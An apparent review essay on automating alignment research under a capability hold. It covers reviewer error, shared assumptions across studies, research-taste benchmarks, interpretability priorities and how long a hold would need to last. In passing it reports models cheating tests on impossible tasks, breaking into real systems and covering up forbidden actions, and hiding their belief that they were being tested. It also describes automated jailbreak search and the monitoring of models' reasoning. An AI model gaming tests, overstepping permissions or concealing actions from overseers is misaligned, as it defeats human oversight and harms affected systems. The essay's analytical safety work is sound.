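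In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. The reader thought one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, so someone had to suspect that one of them measured something other than reabsorption.

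Carlsmith replied that the category concerns how people evaluate an idea, not the thinking needed to produce it. Once an AI suggests that the two experiments measured different things, biologists can test the suggestion. The reader answered that this works only when the AI finds a problem, because nobody can easily verify an AI's report that a paper is missing nothing.

This objection also applies to alignment experiments, as the misleading scores for feature labels showed. Researchers can estimate how often an AI reviewer misses problems by planting some, as Carlsmith suggests, but the estimate covers only the kinds of problems they think to plant.

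### Why people may miss more errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, use a similar division. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people can still reliably do some of them, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The rest are hard-to-supervise tasks, on which people make systematic errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether.

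Physicists corrected that mistake because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on the same process. They describe the final product of automated alignment research as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

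They give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research, even if the AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. One is that developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They find 45 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones. If training eliminates exactly those, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and the next reviewers find about 9. The number of errors found has fallen by 82 percent, but the total has only halved, from 100 to 50.

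AIs may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Future solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. AIs that share training will also tend to share errors, and they can produce so much evidence that people lose track of how the pieces depend on each other.

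Some current errors are easy to catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about tasks that are harder to check.

In the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader expected wasted labour to be a bigger problem than false confidence. People who know that AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. Staying close to their earlier beliefs would be safer than trusting everything, but most of the extra research would then make no difference.

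### Ten studies that share one assumption

Suppose people initially think a model is equally likely to be scheming or honest. A study always clears an honest model, but also clears a scheming one 10 percent of the time. After one study clears the model, the chance that it is scheming falls from 50 to about 9 percent. If the studies' errors are independent, ten such results reduce it to about one in ten billion.

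Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 5 percent chance of being wrong in a way that makes every study clear a scheming model. Each study still has a 10 percent error rate, half of it due to the shared theory. The table shows the chance that the model is scheming after all ten studies have cleared it.

| Number of studies | Independent errors | Half the error rate is shared | All of it is shared |
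|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 4.8% | 9.1% |

When studies share half their error rate, nearly all the gain comes from the second study, and the next 998 add almost nothing. Adding one study that has the same error rate but does not depend on the theory would reduce the chance from 4.8 percent to about 0.5 percent. An AI workforce would therefore do better to look for different kinds of evidence than to repeat one kind.

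People can allow for a shared assumption if they know about it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some links are obvious, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, while others stay hidden until something changes. A reader compared the hidden links to a problem with the models banks used before 2008 to price bundles of mortgages. Those models estimated how likely borrowers were to default together, using data from years in which house prices had only risen, so better statistics on the same data would not have revealed the problem.

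One proposed remedy is to record which assumptions and datasets each study uses, so that when one proves flawed, researchers can immediately see which studies relied on it. A reader who had built prototypes of such a system had not yet found one worth switching to. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry the same information. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its predictions would be scored to measure how much information those studies preserve. People would have less to read, but the new studies could repeat the original errors.

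### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that useful automation of alignment research depends on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of intelligence does. Many plans for automated alignment instead assume that the research is limited mainly by how capable AI is, so it will speed up as more capable and more dangerous models arrive. On that assumption, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

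For example, two companies could run the same model and produce the same 1,000 reports a week, but if one can review 200 and the other 20, the first gets ten times as many checked results. If training a reviewer takes a year, a company that starts training when the critical period begins won't have its new reviewers until after the period ends. A capability hold would give the company time to train them, but most of the hold's first year would go to preparation that could have started earlier.

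The Fermat agents also failed until they had a platform that organized their work, although in that case what they lacked was software. The argument would be much weaker if people could trust AI to do the reviewing, because reviewing capacity would then grow with the number of chips.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also thinks that running experiments is no longer the main constraint, but stresses individual judgement. Researchers have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. In March 2026, Africa expected that AI would not be able to replace people at this for at least 18 months. On this view, cheaper experiments make experienced researchers more valuable, and funders should stop paying for more capacity to run them.

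### Running many agendas instead of choosing one

Bowkis and colleagues classify steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task. The people steering it have to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together cover enough of the problem. They get feedback slowly and rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

With enough copies, a company might not have to choose among agendas. Suppose one of twenty possible agendas will work, and each takes two years to test. Trying them one at a time in random order would take 21 years on average, while trying them all at once would take two years.

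Running many agendas in parallel removes the need to choose among them at the start, but it works only if people can recognise the one that succeeded. More agendas also means fewer reviews for each. At 20 reviews a week, 20 agendas would each get about one a week, or 104 in two years, while 2,000 agendas would each get about one in the whole two years. Agendas that need large experiments would also have to share the available chips.

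A company could drop weak agendas as the research proceeds. If it starts with sixteen and halves the number every three months, one remains after a year, having received a growing share of the resources. But the four decisions must happen in sequence, each based on results from the previous three months. The company would also drop an agenda that looks unpromising for its first six months, even if it would have done well later.

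Some research agendas appear only because earlier work went wrong, as with the successive definitions of a feature. More copies would therefore help most with exploring agendas that people can already describe.

### Tests of AI research judgement

Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well choosing their own direction as starting from a human idea, but people had already chosen the flaws and the benchmarks. Other studies from 2026 test judgement when the goal is less fixed.

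In October, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave seven recent papers on language models to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model proposed and ranked five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. A separate AI then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

The models had many worthwhile ideas. The auditors and other AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick, but taking the experiment it had listed first worked about as well as using its top choice.

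Only about 5 percent of the experiments opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, both alone and in teams. If this holds for larger questions, a thousand copies of a model asked for research agendas could produce many versions of the same few. Kanke relied on AI judges throughout and did not compare the models with human researchers, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better.

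*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work that researchers went on to publish. The models reached only 18 percent of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. They chose the right topics and methods but rarely arrived at the papers' specific approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the AI proposals the lowest ratings, which suggests that the unmatched ideas were not simply opportunities that researchers had missed.

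The most direct evidence on alignment is an Anthropic study from August 2026. According to Kanke, it found that AI judges matched experts' preferences among AI safety proposals little better than chance. Since alignment experts often disagree, no judge could match all of them. Kanke also cites METR's early 2026 finding that none of four leading companies appeared to rely on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

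Predicting results is a different skill from deciding what to study, and *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) treats them as separate tasks. In Kanke's study, the models were better than a simple average of past results at predicting whether their experiments would reach a set threshold. But a researcher with a limited budget also needs to know which results would be worth having.

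Training may improve this. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains models on feedback from the research community to judge and propose ideas likely to have high impact. Impact is a reasonable guide to quality in a mature field, but in alignment, training on it could teach a model to prefer whatever most researchers already believe, including any mistaken assumption they all share.

### AI reviewers, debate and generalisation

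The simplest way to review more reports is to have an AI review them. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 percent of the faulty reports and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. Of the 1,000 weekly reports, it passes 830, of which 20 are faulty. The share of faulty reports falls from 10 to 2.4 percent, and people can spend their time checking the reviewer. But if they check 20 of the passed reports each week, they will find a faulty one only about every second week, so it takes months to measure how good the reviewer is.

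AI reviewers have had some clear successes. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a model that found subtle flaws in an advanced cryptography proof when made to challenge its own conclusions repeatedly. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later found that the certifying program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 results remained. Repairs and a new run brought the number to 203. Agents found and corrected every known error in that project before a person looked at the work.

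Other results are less encouraging. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which 103 teams were randomly assigned to work without AI, with AI assistance, or with AI in the lead to check whether published research could be reproduced. Human teams succeeded 94 percent of the time, AI-assisted teams 91 percent, and AI-led teams about 37 percent. The experiment predates the models of late 2026, which would probably do better. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that automated reviews can read well and still miss a decisive flaw or give too high a score. Adding more AI reviewers may not correct this, because repeated agreement among models is not independent evidence (*Managing Verification Debt*, 2026).

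Debate is meant to make difficult work easier for people to judge. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the weakest step in the other's case, so that a person only has to judge that step. This suits a chain of deductions, where one broken step is enough to reject the conclusion. It is harder to apply to the ten studies that share an assumption, because each could be sound given its stated uncertainty, and the mistake would lie in how someone combined them. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine uncertain, related pieces of evidence, and that experts would still disagree on some of the smaller questions.

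One reader who tests machines such as self-driving vehicles thought Bowkis and colleagues had overstated the problem. Engineers in that field measure how many relevant situations they have tested and search for kinds of situation they have missed. This turns part of a vague question about safety into something they can count. The reader conceded that this does not help with combining related evidence, or with a model that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

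Another approach is to train models on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, a model might be trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then asked to design a test that reveals whether a model is really honest. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the training rewards the model for reproducing their mistakes. Wen and colleagues needed the correct answers to find out that their best training method carried over poorly to code.

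Bowkis and colleagues judge that there has been minimal progress on training AIs to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. They suggest practising on problems whose answers researchers know but the models do not, such as questions settled by studies completed after the models' training data ends. Another option is to use tasks that experts can grade easily and test which methods let non-experts reach the same verdicts.

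A capability hold would help with this kind of testing because evidence about how far to trust a model would not go out of date each time a new one replaced it. If people check 20 of a model's judgements and find no errors, its error rate is probably below about 14 percent. If they checked 20 a week for a year, 1,040 in all, and still found none, the rate would probably be below about 0.3 percent. The count would never include errors that people cannot recognise, however long the hold lasted.

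## Which alignment agendas a frozen AI workforce would speed up

Suppose a capability hold begins now, at the level of the best public models of December 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Companies may run as many copies as their chips allow and train new models up to that level, including deliberately flawed ones, but may not build anything more capable. Being allowed to train new models matters because most agendas other than theory need experimental models.

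### Behavioural evaluations

Copies can run and grade any number of test conversations at once. They can also divide the search for jailbreaks, and the result is easy to check because a disguised request either gets past a safeguard or doesn't. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build a method that finds jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as its whole bug bounty programme, which rewards hundreds of outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system reached this goal in October, almost three months early. The comparison used bounties on the biological weapons filters.

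That work tests how well a filter resists outsiders. Testing what a model would do by itself takes more rounds, because Ahlqvist and colleagues found that repeated revision does more than extra drafts to make audits realistic. A much larger workforce would therefore cover many more situations, but making each one convincing would take longer.

### Training fixes for known flaws

Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten well-defined flaws in small models within days, but Anthropic's experience with its own products has been less encouraging. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online during security tests. The company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It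 had described both problems in earlier system cards, its reports on new models, but later models still had them.

One possible reason is that nobody had put enough work into fixing them, in which case more copies would help a lot. Another is that nobody can measure them well. The flaws in the August study all had public benchmarks, whereas a model's reasoning may look sound at every step even when it rationalizes a convenient conclusion. Researchers could find out which by building a benchmark from some of the incidents, letting agents train against it, and testing the resulting model on scenarios based on the other incidents.

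Large models also take longer to retrain. If a company needs three weeks to retrain and test a production model, it can fit about 17 rounds into a year, no matter how many copies work on the problem. A small model that trains in half an hour allows about 17,500. Copies could use small models to choose better candidates for each of the 17 rounds, but the one method that Wen and colleagues tried in production lost its effect there, so success on a small model is an unreliable guide to what will work in production.

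### Model organisms

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what a detection method should find, so they can score the method. Copies of a frozen AI could train 200 model organisms, one for each combination of ten kinds of flaw, four model sizes and five training recipes, and then examine them all at once.

AI agents can already do some of the work of examining models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

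The serial part of this agenda is a contest between builders and auditors. Once the auditors can find every flaw in one set of models, the builders have to create flaws that are harder to find, which they can't do until they know how the auditors succeeded.

Planted flaws may also differ from flaws that arise by accident. The 200 model organisms would represent only five ways of planting a flaw, so making another thousand in the same ways would provide little evidence about whether the two kinds differ. Copies would help more by searching existing models for accidental flaws and comparing them with planted ones.

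### Interpretability and Anthropic's change of priorities

Labelling is now cheap enough that it seldom limits interpretability research. At the price assumed earlier, describing and testing a million features would cost about $1,600. Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless changed direction over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models' thinking at other levels of detail.

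Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but they are making progress on translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

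To choose between these goals, the team had to judge whether a complete account was achievable, when it would become useful, and which problems were urgent. More labels would not have settled the choice. A larger workforce might have shown sooner how difficult the old goal was, but someone would still have had to decide when to stop pursuing it.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, cited a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

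The translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their audits is an example of what copies could do for the new priorities. It starts from two copies of the model under study. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a text description, and the other reconstructs the snapshot from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the snapshot. The text is not directly rewarded for being true or readable, but by several measures the text became more informative during training.

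In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Once a company has trained such a tool, copies can use it to read millions of snapshots at once. But a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that any particular sentence is true, so each important finding needs a similar independent check.

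Researchers also disagree about the right unit to study. The best-known evidence against studying single neurons was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and car fronts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that the neuron's mixed responses came mostly from ordinary faults in the model's design, made worse by weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in that early model's last layer could be interpreted. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret.

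In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including by using them to predict when a neuron would activate. A forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished model designs.

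Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers will have moved the definition of a feature from neurons to directions and partly back, and many labels describe units that they never needed to extract. AI agents made it practical to test the idea on a large scale, but someone first had to doubt the accepted explanation.

### Scalable oversight

Copies can run thousands of debates on questions with known answers, and researchers can count how often the judge reaches the right answer. Improving the debate method is slower. Africa describes Google DeepMind's work on debate as slow going, even for a very strong team with access to automation. Many of the problems were hard to foresee. For example, AI jurors agreed with each other too often, and the researchers needed benchmarks and datasets to measure improvement. Debaters are also difficult to train because every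 argument depends on the earlier ones, while the reward is infrequent and unreliable.

More copies could build the missing datasets and try many remedies for correlated juries at once. They would help less with finding the next problem, which may not appear until the current one is solved. Experiments with human judges also add delays. If researchers need a week to recruit people, collect their judgements and change the design, twenty rounds take twenty weeks, even if AI does the analysis instantly.

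Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study is some evidence that agents can speed up scalable oversight research, but those agents had a score based on correct answers. Scalable oversight is meant for questions where nobody has such answers, and success on questions with known answers may not carry over.

### Theories of agents and of what a model knows

Theorists of agency look for mathematical descriptions of goal-directed systems that would still apply to much more capable AI. Other researchers study how to get a model to report the information it has. In a standard example, a model guards a diamond that people watch through a camera, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The model may have detected the theft, but if training rewards answers that look correct to people, it could learn to say that the diamond is still there.

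Researchers can work on this second problem in rounds. One person proposes a training method, another describes a situation in which it would fail, and the first revises the proposal. Thousands of copies of an AI could look for such failures at the same time, and a computer could check any formal proofs. But each revision depends on finding a failure in the previous proposal, and people have to decide which imagined failures are serious.

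In an online discussion some years ago, two researchers estimated how much AI might speed up theory. One expected AIs of about human ability to make it 5 to 10 times faster, mainly by thinking faster than people, and thought a gain above 30 times was possible but was not confident of it. The other agreed that 5 to 10 times was plausible but considered 30 times highly unlikely, except for work the field already knows how to do, such as patching specific problems.

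The more optimistic researcher believed that some theorists mostly need answers to fairly straightforward mathematical problems. The sceptic asked why those theorists did not then hire more mathematicians. AI was also too weak at mathematics to help much at the time, but that changed with the proofs of autumn 2026.

By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to take over 90 percent of the serial work for a tenfold gain and almost 97 percent for a thirtyfold one. With a thirtyfold gain, a theorist with a 40-hour week would have only 80 minutes to direct and understand what is now a week's progress. The sceptic similarly argued that people could not absorb a month of progress in a day. If AIs absorbed the progress and chose the next steps themselves, people would no longer be supervising the work closely.

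### The agendas compared

The table gives the likely effect of a much larger AI workforce at the December 2026 level.

| Agenda | Likely effect | What would still take time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | Much wider coverage | Making scenarios realistic | Experiment |
| Training fixes for known flaws | Large gain on small models, smaller gain on production models | Retraining and testing large models | Experiment for small models, judgement for large ones |
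| Model organisms | Large gain | Designing flaws that the latest methods miss | Mostly judgement, with some experiments on auditing |
| Interpretability | Large gain in describing and monitoring models, unclear for a full account | Choosing the units and the goal | Experiment for description, judgement for the rest |
| Scalable oversight | Moderate gain | Finding and fixing unexpected problems in turn | Mostly judgement |
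| Theory | Perhaps 5 to 10 times faster, mainly from running speed | Choosing definitions and understanding results | Judgement |

Even the verdicts based on experiments involve some guesswork. The experiments show that AI can do the work, but none measured how much faster an agenda progresses when only the number of AI copies changes.

### Africa's forecast by type of task

Africa's forecast from March 2026 divides research by type of task, and every agenda contains several of the types.

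| Type of task | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified plan | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months for most alignment tasks |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | AI does roughly week-long projects by mid-2027, if progress continues at its recent pace |
| Making a vague worry precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI as a sparring partner, with no major change within 18 months |
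| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa tentatively expected well-specified mathematical work to lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months, which now looks too cautious. The forecast for making worries precise is harder to check, and Africa called the numerical evidence on it thin. That forecast matters a great deal because three of the five agendas Africa's team was following had not yet found the right precise questions.

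The forecast also assumes that models keep improving, which a hold would prevent. Progress on those three agendas would depend heavily on how well a frozen model can help people find precise questions. If it only doubles their speed, as Africa guessed, people would not find those questions much sooner, even with billions of copies.

Strategic judgement might be less of a limit. Africa mentions Carlsmith's view that people could verify a safety case (an argument that a system is safe) through several independent lines of evidence. If that works, researchers could assemble much of the case from narrower results that AI helps produce.

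These are estimates by individuals. No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers how much AI labour would speed up each agenda.

### How long a hold would have to last

How long alignment takes depends heavily on how fast an AI workforce can do serial work. The table shows how much serial work the workforce could finish during a hold, measured in the years it would take human researchers at their current speed. The first speed is Africa's guess for making worries precise, and the other two are from the discussion of theory.

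| Length of hold | 2 times human speed | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 60 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 100 years | 300 years |

One of Soares's hypothetical 25-year pieces of serial work would fit into a two-year hold at 30 times human speed, but not at 10 times. At twice human speed, it would not fit into a ten-year hold. So people who disagree about the length of a hold may agree about how much serial work remains and disagree only about how much faster AI can do it.

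Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and that even with AI speeding up safety research, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland calls the companies' plans for aligning it nebulous. The estimate implies that some of the remaining work will take a long time even with a very large AI workforce, either because it is serial or because people cannot trust the results. Lifland does not say how much of it is serial. Requiring high confidence also adds time, since researchers have to look for unknown failures as well as fix the known ones.

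Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Smaller measures may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than their stated length. In Lifland's model, delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones those capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment, and he writes in the November sequel that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, the view that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

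Amodei does not discuss serial work directly, but the plan makes most sense if the remaining problems require careful training, testing and study of current models. Companies can divide much of that work. If the problems require a new theory of minds instead, a year or two would be enough only if AI completed the serial steps many times faster than people.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, wants everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is for the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange one among themselves. He wants to keep this fallback, called Plan C, available in case governments fail to agree. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes how it would work. The safety-minded companies first build as long a lead as they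 can. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

A late pause gives researchers the strongest AI to work with, so each month should produce more. It will succeed if that AI can do nearly all of the remaining work and the serial part can be finished before a rival catches up. An earlier essay, which called the idea a surgical pause, used the example of a rival two years behind and recommended pausing for just under two years. It also said that the length of the lead and the timing of dangerous AI might not be known. With a six-month lead, even a thirtyfold speedup allows only 15 years' worth of serial work. Serial work that people and current models can already do should therefore start early, whatever happens later.

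In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) doubts that companies would stop at the right time, because AI would by then be worth so much money that they would be strongly tempted to continue. AI would also probably help capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. A binding hold would remove the second problem by stopping capability research, but a company that pauses to use up its lead would still have rivals doing that research. Dickens acknowledges that public anger over lost jobs could make a later pause easier.

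Much of the disagreement about Plan C concerns other matters. Vitalik objects that it amounts to a race in which each side thinks it should win. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause will probably not happen and that a good outcome may well depend on the fallback, but expects reasonable calls for companies to stop now to help the fallback more than they harm it. One disputed claim is that racing uses up valuable time, which was also Soares's concern.

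### What frozen models can reveal about stronger ones

A hold could also deprive researchers of evidence about more capable models. One critic of pauses points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the alignment community had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent its time on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments. Researchers couldn't measure how well Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning until the model existed. A model frozen today may lack some failures that its successors would have.

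One reply is that researchers can test their methods on existing models of different strengths. They could develop a method using only weak models, predict how well it will work on stronger ones, and try it without further changes. Some studies have already made simpler comparisons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and their tool's text descriptions became more informative during training on all three. The fixes Chen and colleagues selected still worked on somewhat larger models, but the method Wen and colleagues took into production did not.

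Copies could test whether hundreds of methods carry over from one model generation to the next, but a hold keeps the number of generations fixed. Suppose a method has worked all five times researchers moved it to the next generation. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no initial opinion about the method, gives a 6 in 7 chance that it will work the next time. More tests on the same generations would measure past results more precisely but hardly change this estimate.

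The AI researchers may also already know the results they are asked to predict. A current model has probably read about the failures of models from 2025 and 2026, so when it predicts them from experiments on older models, it may be remembering them. An AI trained only on older text could make the predictions instead, but it might be worse at research.

Tests across generations are better at finding methods that gradually stop working than at finding failures that appear suddenly above the frozen level. In the discussion about speeding up theory, the sceptic pointed out that people can study a model before deploying it but not before training it, so they can't examine in advance a model that might be dangerous during training. The other researcher suggested the nearer goal of making AIs of about human ability trustworthy and then having them work on aligning the next generation. The objection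 is much weaker against this plan because the frozen models are the ones people would need to trust. But the sceptic suspected that making them trustworthy requires the same basic understanding as aligning far more capable systems.

Raising the limit in small steps, as in Plan A, would supply new evidence. Before each step, researchers could write down which failures they expect in the next model, and afterwards compare their predictions with what they find. Copies could prepare the predictions and run the tests in parallel, but each comparison would have to wait for a new model. Ten steps with six months of testing each would take five years.
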